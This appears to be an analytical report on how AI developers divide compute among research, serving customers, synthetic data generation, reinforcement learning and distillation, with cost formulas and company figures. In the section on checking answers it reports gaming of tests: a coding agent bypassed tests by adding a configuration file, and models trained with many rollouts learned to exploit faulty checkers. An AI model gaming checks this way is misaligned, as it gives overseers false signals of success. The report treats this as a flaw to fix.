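In late 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let them train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opted out. By default, they did not train on data from business accounts or from companies that paid to build on their models. These terms may have changed since.

The exclusion matters because the customers who bring in the most money may supply the least data. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who paid by usage. Under the 2025 terms, Anthropic could not have trained on most of the data from that usage without the customers' permission.

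### When customers take chips from research

A developer can buy more chips over a year or two, but in any given week it has to divide the ones it has between research and users. OpenAI faced this problem in March 2025, when its new image generator became hugely popular. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a company video in which Brockman said that OpenAI moved "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand, and called this "sacrificing the future for the present". He was arguing for more spending on data centres, so he had a reason to emphasise the harm to research, and he didn't say how much research OpenAI lost. Its R&D capacity still grew three- to fourfold over 2025.

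Products also compete with each other for compute. By the time of the Kantrowitz interview, OpenAI had shut down its video generator, and Brockman said the company wouldn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. OpenAI also dropped video because it used a different kind of model, which was hard to develop alongside the main one.

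A developer can also protect its compute for research by limiting how much customers use its models. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's capacity wasn't keeping up with demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that such limits fall mostly on monthly subscriptions because a customer who uses a model ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve but pays the same flat fee. Companies can also save compute by sending easy questions to a smaller model.

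Anthropic's accounts suggest that research benefited from this arrangement. Kahn's figure for serving was up 135% on a year earlier, which implies about $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025. Serving's share of the compute and infrastructure totals reported by EconoTimes fell from about 44% to 27%, and the amount left for research and other uses grew fivefold. Kahn puts R&D compute alone at $9.7 billion, which is more than EconoTimes' total for all compute, so the two figures must cover different things. On Kahn's figures, serving's share would be lower, at about 20%.

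Developers with less hardware may face a harder choice between serving users and doing research. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", according to Business Today (2026). Lin contrasted this with the massive amount of compute OpenAI devotes to next-generation research. Alibaba's experience may not be typical of Chinese developers, since Z.ai spent only 5% of its compute budget on serving in the first half of 2025.

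The evidence is strongest for the financial return. Anthropic's accounts and loans show that customers' payments, and the expectation of more, fund chips on a scale that far exceeds any visible loss to research from serving. The published gains from usage data are small or narrow by comparison, and a developer could probably get much of that information from fewer users. Losing the capacity to serve customers would therefore most harm a developer that relies on them for money, and the harm to its research might take a year or more to appear.

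## How does running a model produce training data?

Developers can turn inference into training data without serving customers. They can have a model write text for pre-training, or have it attempt problems and train on the results. Both methods need more than chips, such as good source documents or a reliable way to check answers. More capacity to run models yields more useful data only while those inputs last.

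### Writing and rewriting text for pre-training

Developers turned to synthetic text for pre-training as good web text became harder to find. The usual process has five steps:

1. The developer gives a model a source document and an instruction, for example to turn the document into questions and answers. Alternatively, it gives the model only a topic and has it write from scratch.
2. The model generates the new text.
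3. Filters remove text that is garbled, repetitive or otherwise poor.
4. Deduplication software removes near-copies, since similar prompts tend to produce similar text.
5. The developer mixes the remaining text with human-written text.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, ran a controlled study of this process in *BeyondWeb* (2025). It trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens and differed only in their data. When comparing synthetic datasets, the company drew 40% of the tokens from the synthetic set and 60% from RedPajama, a collection of web text with little filtering. It averaged each model's accuracy over 14 benchmarks.

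The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the company's own synthetic data scored 63.7%. That was 7.1 points above a model trained on RedPajama alone and 2.6 points above one trained with Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset from Nvidia. After only 23 billion tokens, the model matched the RedPajama model's score at 180 billion, which cut training compute by 87%.

Some of the 7.1 points probably came from choosing better documents, because DatologyAI rewrote a high-quality selection of web pages and RedPajama is largely unselected. Nemotron-Synth also starts from selected pages, so the 2.6-point gain better indicates how much a good rewriting method adds over an ordinary one. DatologyAI was testing its own product, and on models far smaller than frontier models.

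The study's results on why rewriting works are more useful for estimating how much inference rewriting needs. Training on summaries of web pages worked as well as training on Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a larger model wrote from scratch. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from packing more information into each token, which doesn't require a very knowledgeable writer. Training on a model's continuations of web pages was only slightly better than training on the same pages again. Rewriting pages as conversations, which make up 2.7% of web text, helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off. A rewriting model with 8 billion parameters produced only slightly better data than one with 3 billion.

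Rewriting text with a small model takes little compute compared with training a large model on the result. Suppose a 3-billion-parameter model reads a trillion tokens and writes a trillion more, which are then used to train a 70-billion-parameter model. By the 2N and 6N rules, the rewriting takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and the training takes 4.2 × 10²³, or 35 times as much. Even if the rewriting achieves only a third of the utilisation of training, it adds less than 9% to the chip time. If a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the text from scratch at that utilisation, generation would take as much chip time as training.

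Datasets that models write from scratch tend to be small, possibly because of the cost of generating them. Cosmopedia has about 27 billion tokens, and DatologyAI needed 72 billion for its 8-billion-parameter runs, so it had to go through the dataset between two and three times. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported heavy use of rewriting or gains from it.

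Developers are more wary of synthetic text they did not make themselves. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek filters mass-produced, auto-generated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk that training on model output will degrade the new model.

### Rejection sampling

When a program can check answers, a developer can filter them for correctness as well as quality. In rejection sampling, a model generates several answers to each problem, the program compares them with a known solution or runs tests on them, and the developer fine-tunes a model on the answers that pass.

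*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives a small example from travel planning, where an agent must look up flights, hotels and restaurants and satisfy a list of constraints. A large DeepSeek model attempted 5,000 cases, and 1,198 of the attempts solved the task and followed the required format. The researchers used those successful attempts to fine-tune models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters before starting reinforcement learning.

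At a 24% pass rate, each usable answer takes just over four attempts on average. If the model that generates the answers is the same size as the one that learns from them, generation takes about 8.3N FLOP per usable token, compared with 6N to train on it once. Harder problems require more compute, with generation reaching 200N FLOP per usable token at a 1% pass rate. The method also discards the failed attempts, and the answers it keeps come disproportionately from easy problems.

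DeepSeek used a related method to combine the skills of several models in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, then used them to generate training data for the final model. Models trained on this data performed slightly worse than the specialists, but further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

For *DeepSeek-V4*, the final model wrote its own answers, and more than ten specialist models supplied the probabilities they would have given each possible next token. This provides feedback on every token rather than only on whole answers, but DeepSeek has to run both the final model and the specialists.

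### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Reinforcement learning also starts with attempts at a problem, but it uses the failures too, and it generates new attempts as the model changes. The basic loop is as follows:

1. The current model generates several rollouts for each prompt in a batch.
2. A checker or another model scores every rollout.
3. The training software works out how much better or worse each rollout did than expected. This number is its advantage.
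4. An update makes the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The new parameters go to the chips that run inference, and the loop starts again.

Developers can store rewritten web text and use it to train several models. Rollouts lose their value much faster because each update changes how the model behaves. Reinforcement learning can tolerate slightly outdated rollouts, but the model must keep generating new ones throughout training.

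Many developers calculate the advantage with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the formula for rollout i in a group of answers to the same prompt:

advantage of i = (score of i − group's average score) ÷ (group's standard deviation + ε)

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, and each success scores 1 and each failure 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. *DeepSeek-V3.2* leaves out the division, which would make the advantages 0.75 and −0.25.

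GRPO needs several rollouts because it compares each answer's score with the group's average. With a single rollout, the score would always equal the average, so the advantage would be zero. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, can work with one rollout because it trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the score. GRPO removes the critic and uses more inference instead.

A group also teaches the model nothing if every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, although it costs as much to generate as any other. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures is:

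1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Model's success rate on the problem | 4 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% |

The same figures apply to very easy problems, so a 95% success rate gives the same chances as a 5% rate. Four rollouts are usually enough for a problem that the model solves half the time, but a problem at the edge of its ability may need dozens. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) explains that production systems use large batches to find enough successes, typically about 8,000 rollouts per update for a 32-billion-parameter model.

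Agents add to the scale because each needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can edit files and run programs. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs of coding agents in two weeks. Moonshot created about 51 million while training and testing its Kimi K3 model, according to *Beyond One Million Tokens, Kimi K3 Starts Learning to "Pause"* (Xu, 2026). There are fewer rollouts than sandboxes, at least at Amazon, which uses one sandbox for the agent's work and normally another for grading it.

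### How much of the time goes to generating rollouts?

In 2024, reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that all post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. Developers could therefore increase reinforcement learning 10- or even 100-fold before doubling total training compute, as Ord pointed out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). Ord also found that reinforcement learning taught one Anthropic model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning increases the compute needed for every later rollout.

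In some smaller projects, reinforcement learning now uses the most compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which adapted existing models to Cantonese, used 1,697 chip-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage and 327 for its other training stages combined. These figures exclude the original pre-training, which other developers had done.

Generation takes up much of this time because its utilisation is low. A few long answers can also hold up a whole batch. In one batch that *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 99% of the answers finished within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. In tests by *History Rhymes* (2025), the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation stage.

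*CantoneseLLM v2* shows how much the length of answers affects the share of time spent on generation. In an early stage, generation took 23% of the time for the larger model, and updating parameters took 41%. When the project moved on to long reasoning, generation rose to 87%.

Better software can reduce the time. In speculative decoding, a method that uses little compute predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all at once. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and a whole training step about 1.4 times as fast, with no visible loss of accuracy. The table gives its measurements without speculative decoding, alongside those from other studies.

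| Measured by | Setting | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Ordinary requests; long reasoning | 49%; 58% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7-billion-parameter model | 58–71% |
| *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* | Two reasoning set-ups | 65–72% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Long reasoning, smaller and larger model | 81%; 87% |
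| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens, code and mathematics | 84%; 91% |

Several of these works propose ways to speed up generation, so their researchers had a reason to study cases where it is slow. In most of the measurements, training also waited for the whole batch to finish. Amazon instead ran generation and training at the same time on separate chips, with eight chips for each in most runs. Overall, the evidence suggests that generation usually takes between half and nine-tenths of the chip time in reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks.

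### A worked example

If a model with 30 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 100,000 prompts, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model generates 16 billion tokens.

- Generating them takes 2 × 30 billion × 16 billion, or 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- Training on all of them takes 6 × 30 billion × 16 billion, or 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic. Converting this to chip time requires utilisation rates, which this report assumes are 5% for generation and 25% for training. These assumed rates imply an average of 12.5% for the whole process, which is within the higher of the two ranges that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning.

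An H100 peaks at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At the assumed utilisation, generation takes about 5,400 chip-hours and training about 3,200, so generation accounts for about 62% of the chip-hours. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the rollouts, perhaps because many groups contained only successes or only failures, training drops to about 800 chip-hours and generation's share rises to 87%.

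More generally, if the developer keeps a fraction k of the rollouts, and training achieves r times the utilisation of generation, then:

generation's share of chip time = 1 ÷ (1 + 3k/r)

With r = 5, this gives the shares above. If the developer trained on everything it generated, r would have to be about 30 for generation's share to reach 91%, as in the mathematics runs in *History Rhymes*. A value that high is plausible when many chips sit idle until the longest answers finish. Much of generation's share may therefore come from poor scheduling, which developers can improve without buying more chips.

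The example leaves out attention, the time needed to read prompts and tool outputs, and any reference copy of the model. Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens at 25% utilisation would take as much chip time as about 350 rounds of this size. For a larger model such as Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token according to *Kimi K3* (2026), each round would need about three and a half times as much compute.

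### When chips are the limit, and when tasks or checkers are

Inference capacity rarely limits the supply of rewritten web text, since a small model can do the rewriting. Good source documents and varied ways of rewriting them are scarcer. DatologyAI found that variety was critical for synthetic data to keep helping in training runs of trillions of tokens.

Reinforcement learning is much more likely to be slowed by inference than by sandboxes. In a sample of Amazon's runs, sandboxes were idle for 74 to 91% of their lifetime while the model generated its next action. Xu gives a figure of up to 98% for Kimi K3. Agents could therefore finish their tasks much sooner if the model ran faster, while faster sandboxes would make little difference.

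The sandboxes run on ordinary processors and are fairly easy to supply. DeepSeek needed millions at once to train its latest Flash model, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one server can hold more than 2,500. At that density, a million sandboxes would need about 400 servers. Starting many at once can still cause delays. Yan and colleagues found that bursts of requests could overload a cluster's shared networking even when the cluster had spare processors.

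A developer can also generate rollouts on chips that would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek built a service that pauses rollouts when a more urgent job needs the chips, saves every token written so far and resumes later. Restarting the interrupted rollouts would have biased the training data toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. A developer could use a similar system to run rollouts on its serving chips when customer demand is low, giving it more capacity for producing data than the formal split between research and serving suggests.

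#### Finding enough tasks

Extra rollouts help only if the developer has tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. *DeepSeek-V3.2* used about 85,000 agent tasks, including 50,275 model-written search questions and 24,667 coding tasks drawn from real software projects. For general tasks such as planning trips, DeepSeek kept only those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments. Screening a task this way could take more rollouts than a typical GRPO group contains.

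Models now do much of the work of creating tasks. For the coding tasks in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the process works as follows:

1. One agent checks whether a software project can run in a sandbox, then designs a task and the criteria for judging it.
2. A second agent installs the software, writes the tests and removes any traces of the solution.
3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspection agent looks for errors and for ways to cheat.
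5. If it finds problems, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the checks again.

Other developers have automated this work too. *Kimi K2* (Bai et al., 2025) describes a large pipeline for synthesising agent data, and Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Open Day* announcement describes large-scale task synthesis for reasoning, general agents and coding. Alibaba produced the data for every training stage of its research agent without human annotators, according to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). A developer that is short of tasks may therefore need more inference to generate them.

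These systems still need material from the real world. DeepSeek started from public code and from work sessions that its employees and outside partners had shared, so it needed some users but not a mass market.

DeepSeek kept its training methods essentially unchanged for V4.1-Flash and attributes nearly all of the improvement from post-training to better and more varied synthetic tasks and environments. This is the company's own judgement, and DeepSeek also used more rollouts when it introduced the new tasks, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Scores on coding benchmarks kept rising as DeepSeek ran more steps of reinforcement learning, but it plotted them against training steps rather than FLOP or chip-hours, so the charts don't show how much compute each improvement took.

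#### Checking the answers

An unreliable checker can make additional rollouts harmful. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference solutions to software problems, all of which should have passed, and found that 15 passed or failed depending on the test conditions. For 11 of those, the result changed when the sandbox had no internet access. For two other tasks, the tests passed even when the agent had changed nothing. One of Amazon's earlier agents had learned to bypass the tests by adding a configuration file.

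Running more rollouts gives a model more chances to find such flaws. If one in a thousand rollouts in the worked example exploited a faulty test, the training data would contain 1,600 false successes, and training on them would make the model more likely to exploit the test again. The developer would then gain more from fixing its tests than from adding chips.

Tasks such as writing or open-ended research have no simple test. For these, *DeepSeek-V4* describes having the model grade its own outputs against written criteria and training it to grade better. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations, but the model must be run again to judge what it has written. Whether this extra inference produces useful data depends on how well the model can recognise a good answer.

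Even with good tasks and reliable checkers, a fixed set of problems yields less over time as the model learns to solve more of them. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model made a disproportionate share of its improvement early in training, while generation time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts. A developer with few new tasks would therefore lose relatively little if it had to cut rollouts late in a run. A developer with many new, checkable problems that its model had only begun to solve would lose much more from the same cut.

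## How can developers trade training compute against the cost of running a model?

A developer can use more compute in training to get a model that takes less compute to run, or use less in training and more each time the model runs. It can also train a small model to imitate a large one. These choices partly determine how much deployment compute a developer needs, so a developer short of chips for running models can make up some of the shortage by training differently.

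### Training a smaller model for longer

DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 gave a formula for how well a language model predicts text:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

Loss is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. More parameters and more tokens both reduce the loss, so a small model trained on many tokens can match a larger one trained on fewer. The usual rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, though the formula gives a higher ratio for large models.

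That rule ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and the number of tokens the model would handle in use, then found the model size and training length that minimised the total cost of training and running it. The table shows their results for a model that handles 5 trillion tokens over its life and is as good as a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters.

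| | Chinchilla-style | Lowest lifetime FLOP | Lowest lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion | 12.1 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 52 | 199 | about 1,400 |
| Saving | – | 16% of FLOP | 58% of cost |

The model with the lowest lifetime FLOP takes 15% more compute to train than the Chinchilla-style model and 45% less to run. The model that costs the least money is even smaller, because Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips achieve 50% utilisation in training but only 1% when generating text. The cheapest size would fall between the two if utilisation during generation were 10%, the figure Somala gives.

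To check that small models keep learning for this long, they trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling as they added data, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But it fell more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted to ordinary training runs, and they tested ratios above 1,000 only on the smallest model. The 58% saving, which needs about 1,400 tokens per parameter, is therefore probably too optimistic. The 16% saving needs a ratio within the range they tested, though they tested it on smaller models.

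Average loss can also hide gaps in what a small model learns. Huang and colleagues found that a model below a critical size cannot learn rare and complex tasks, however much data it sees, because common tasks use up its limited capacity (cited in Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*).

Developers have nonetheless gone far toward training smaller models on more data. Ruiloba Portilla found that the size of models relative to their Chinchilla-optimal size was falling by about half every 15 months. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained every model in its Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens. For the model with 8 billion parameters, that is 4,500 tokens per parameter, or 225 times the rule of thumb of 20.

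The main practical difficulty is that a developer must choose the model's size before it knows how many people will use it. If few do, the extra training compute is wasted.

### Thinking longer and sampling more answers

A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more compute on each one. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and generating each step takes inference compute. Alternatively, the model can produce many answers, and a program can pick one that passes a test.

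Ord estimated how much of the improvement in early reasoning models came from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then read off the score it would have reached with as few tokens as the older model. The difference between that score and the older model's is the gain from reinforcement learning alone, and the rest of the improvement came from writing more tokens.

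| Benchmark | Total gain | From reinforcement learning alone | From longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 34 points | 6 points | 28 points (82%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24 points | 9 points | 15 points (63%) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 49 points | 4 points | 45 points (92%) |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had studied the same two models and attributed only about half of the gain to longer reasoning. They measured the effect of training by switching off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning mode. But Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much as the older model, so they attributed some of the benefit of extra tokens to training, which Ord's method corrects for.

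Both estimates rest on one pair of models from one company, and both models are now about two years old. The split between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also depends partly on how credit is assigned, because the older model could not have made good use of such long reasoning without the reinforcement learning. Ord's figures are better evidence of how developers pay for the improvement than of what caused it. Developers pay for training once, but reasoning 30 times as long makes every answer about 30 times as expensive.

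Longer thinking can only partly make up for less training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared public test results for models trained with different amounts of compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, one group of models needed about 111,300 tokens for the whole benchmark, while models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4. Scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

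The value of extra thinking varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla also compared OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as fast with additional tokens as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more from additional tokens.

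Developers can both train a smaller model for longer and sample many answers from it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that when a developer plans to sample many answers, the best model is substantially smaller and trained for longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests. A smaller model uses less compute per answer, so the developer can sample more answers with the same compute. The finding held on eight tasks and after post-training, but the researchers have not yet tested it at larger scales.

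The best choice also depends on who will use the model. Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* predicted in 2023 that companies would release cheap-to-run versions to the public and keep more expensive, more capable ones for internal use or a few customers. A developer's researchers could therefore use stronger AI than its customers do, even if both groups use the same trained model.

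### Why spending might settle near parity

Epoch AI argued that these exchanges should push developers towards spending similar amounts on training and inference. Suppose that T is training compute, I is the total inference compute over all of a model's uses, and performance stays the same as long as this quantity is constant:

Tᵃ × Iᵇ

The exponents a and b describe how much each kind of compute contributes. The cheapest combination follows in three steps:

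1. If the developer raises T by 1%, it can cut I by about (a ÷ b)% without losing performance.
2. The change costs 1% of T and saves (a ÷ b)% of I. It is worth making as long as the saving is larger than the cost.
3. At the cheapest point the two are equal, so T = (a ÷ b) × I, or **T ÷ I = a ÷ b**.

If the exponents are equal, the developer should use the same amount of compute for training and inference. For example, a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each, which would cut its total from 101 units to 20 with no loss of performance. Modest differences between the exponents don't change the best split much. For the best split to use ten times as much compute for training as for inference, a would have to be ten times b.

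The result applies to whatever the developer is trying to minimise. If the developer minimises spending and the exponents are equal, it should spend the same amount of money on training and inference, even though inference would then use fewer FLOP than training.

#### How good is the evidence for the exponents?

The exponents come from measured exchange rates. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated how far a developer could push each technique before having to give up more than six times as much of one kind of compute to save the other. The last column below applies the formula to the average exchange rate over each range.

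| Technique | Tested on | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Training's best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training smaller models for longer | Language | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
| Searching more moves during play | The board game Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Pruning (removing unneeded parameters) | Image models | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | about 50% |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check | Code | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
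| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | Code and mathematics | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

These techniques differ a great deal, yet they all imply that training should take between about a third and two-thirds of total compute. Ord reads the research similarly. In his reading, ten times as much inference is often worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, which implies a training share of 50 to 67%.

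Ruiloba Portilla's newer comparison puts the best share of compute for training at 54% if inference is measured in tokens. But a larger model uses more FLOP per token. If the models with ten times the training compute were about three times the size, the smaller models would have needed only about 4.6 times as much inference in FLOP, and the best share for training would be about 40%.

The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. Epoch AI's measurements are from 2023 or earlier, and two of the five techniques were tested on board games and image models. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* models output as proportional to I × Tᶜ, with c around 1, which also implies parity. But the estimate of c comes from Epoch AI's earlier work, so it isn't independent evidence. Epoch AI adds that c is very uncertain and that developers can usually trade training compute against running compute over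 only a few orders of magnitude.

The exponents may also change as a model trains. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studied a simplified mathematical model in which training made repeated attempts more productive. While that effect was still growing, it was best to train more than the amount a formula with constant exponents would give.

#### Do the company figures fit?

The spending figures for the largest companies seem to fit the argument well. Serving accounted for between a third and a half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and about 40% of Anthropic's. Z.ai's share, 5%, doesn't fit, but it leaves out the serving done by other firms, which run Z.ai's published models on their own chips.

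Whether spending on training and serving is comparable depends on what counts as training. The exponents describe the compute used to train a particular model, which is closest to a final training run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 7% of its compute budget on final runs and 26% on serving, so serving cost nearly four times as much. The two are comparable only if training includes experiments and all other R&D, and nobody has measured an exponent for those.

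Timing also matters, because a developer trains a model before serving it. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $6 to 8 billion on serving in 2025, and these amounts are closer to each other than its R&D and serving spending within 2024. The figures support Epoch AI's broad prediction that neither kind of spending will exceed the other tenfold, but they can't confirm the mechanism, because companies could end up spending similar amounts on research and customers for many other reasons.

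If the argument is right and the exponents are equal, a developer that lost half its inference capacity could still serve the same users at the same performance by training its next model with twice as much compute. It would need enough training chips, and its users would have to wait for the new model.

### Distillation

Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. For each position in a text, both models give a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which developers usually measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

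divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Suppose the text so far is "The dog chased the", and the teacher gives "cat" 70%, "ball" 20% and "squirrel" 10%. If the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.085. If the student's probabilities move to 65%, 22% and 13%, the divergence falls to about 0.007. It reaches zero when the two models agree exactly.

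The teacher's probabilities show the student how plausible each possible next word was, so each token carries more information than in ordinary training, where the student sees only the word that came next in the text.

#### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how well this works in pre-training. Most of them worked at Apple. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and found that this formula predicted the student's loss to within about 1%:

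student's loss = teacher's loss + m × (A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ)ᵞ

N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The constants were fitted to the new experiments. The factor m depends on the teacher's loss and on how that loss compares with the loss the student would reach through ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

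When a teacher model improves beyond a certain point, its student can no longer imitate it well, and the student's loss rises. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this "capacity gap" to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on their size.

The teacher also has to run, and someone has to train it first. By the usual rules of thumb, the total compute for distillation has three parts:

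- **Training the student:** 6 × student's parameters × student's training tokens
- **Running the teacher:** 2 × teacher's parameters × student's training tokens
- **Training the teacher:** 6 × teacher's parameters × teacher's training tokens

If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, running the teacher takes 20N FLOP per token and training the student takes 6N, where N is the student's parameter count. Distillation therefore takes about 4.3 times as much compute per token as ordinary training, even when the teacher already exists.

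Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only under two conditions. First, the developer must already have a teacher, or have other uses for the one it trains, such as serving customers or teaching several students. Second, the student's training budget must be below a limit that rises with the student's size. Above that limit, ordinary training does as well or better. A developer that has no teacher and wants only one small model is better off training that model directly.

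When a compute budget above about 10²⁵ FLOP has to cover training the teacher, running it and training the student, the best plan spends a third to a half of the compute on running the teacher. For a student of up to about 3 billion parameters, most of the compute is split evenly between training the student and running the teacher. For students above about 10 billion parameters, training the teacher takes another equal share. A developer can reduce the inference needed per student by saving the teacher's probabilities and reusing them for several students.

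These results come from English web text and measure only loss. They don't show how well distillation transfers long reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, which developers mostly add after pre-training.

#### Teacher text and on-policy distillation

After pre-training, developers distil models in two main ways. The simpler way is to train the student on answers the teacher writes. This can work without the teacher's probabilities. But the student trains only on the teacher's text, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes.

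In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the answers and learns from the probabilities that the teacher would have given each token. DeepSeek used this method to combine its specialist models in V4.

Developers often use both methods in turn. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) gives a small example with two Qwen3 models:

1. The student first trained on 20,000 solutions that the teacher had written.
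2. It then wrote four answers to each of 50,000 other prompts, and the teacher's probabilities guided its training on those 200,000 answers.

The first stage used the divergence above, which heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to text that the teacher gives a high probability. The second stage reversed the roles of p and q, which penalises the student for writing text that the teacher gives a low probability. The teacher has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, while the student uses all 4 billion of its own, so the student needs less memory but no less arithmetic per token.

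On-policy distillation is largely an inference workload. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replacing one 4-billion-parameter teacher with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters each raised the time per training step by 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds. Generating the student's answers took most of the time. The extra models only had to read finished text, which chips can process in parallel.

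A much larger teacher would take up more of the chip time. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, and utilisation is 5% for generation and 25% for everything else, as in the earlier rollout example, running the teacher takes about 56% of the chip time and generating answers takes 28%. Updating the student takes the remaining 17% or so.

#### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

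Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, using only mathematics and coding problems. Both methods started from the same version of Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on text generated by a teacher model.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
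| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

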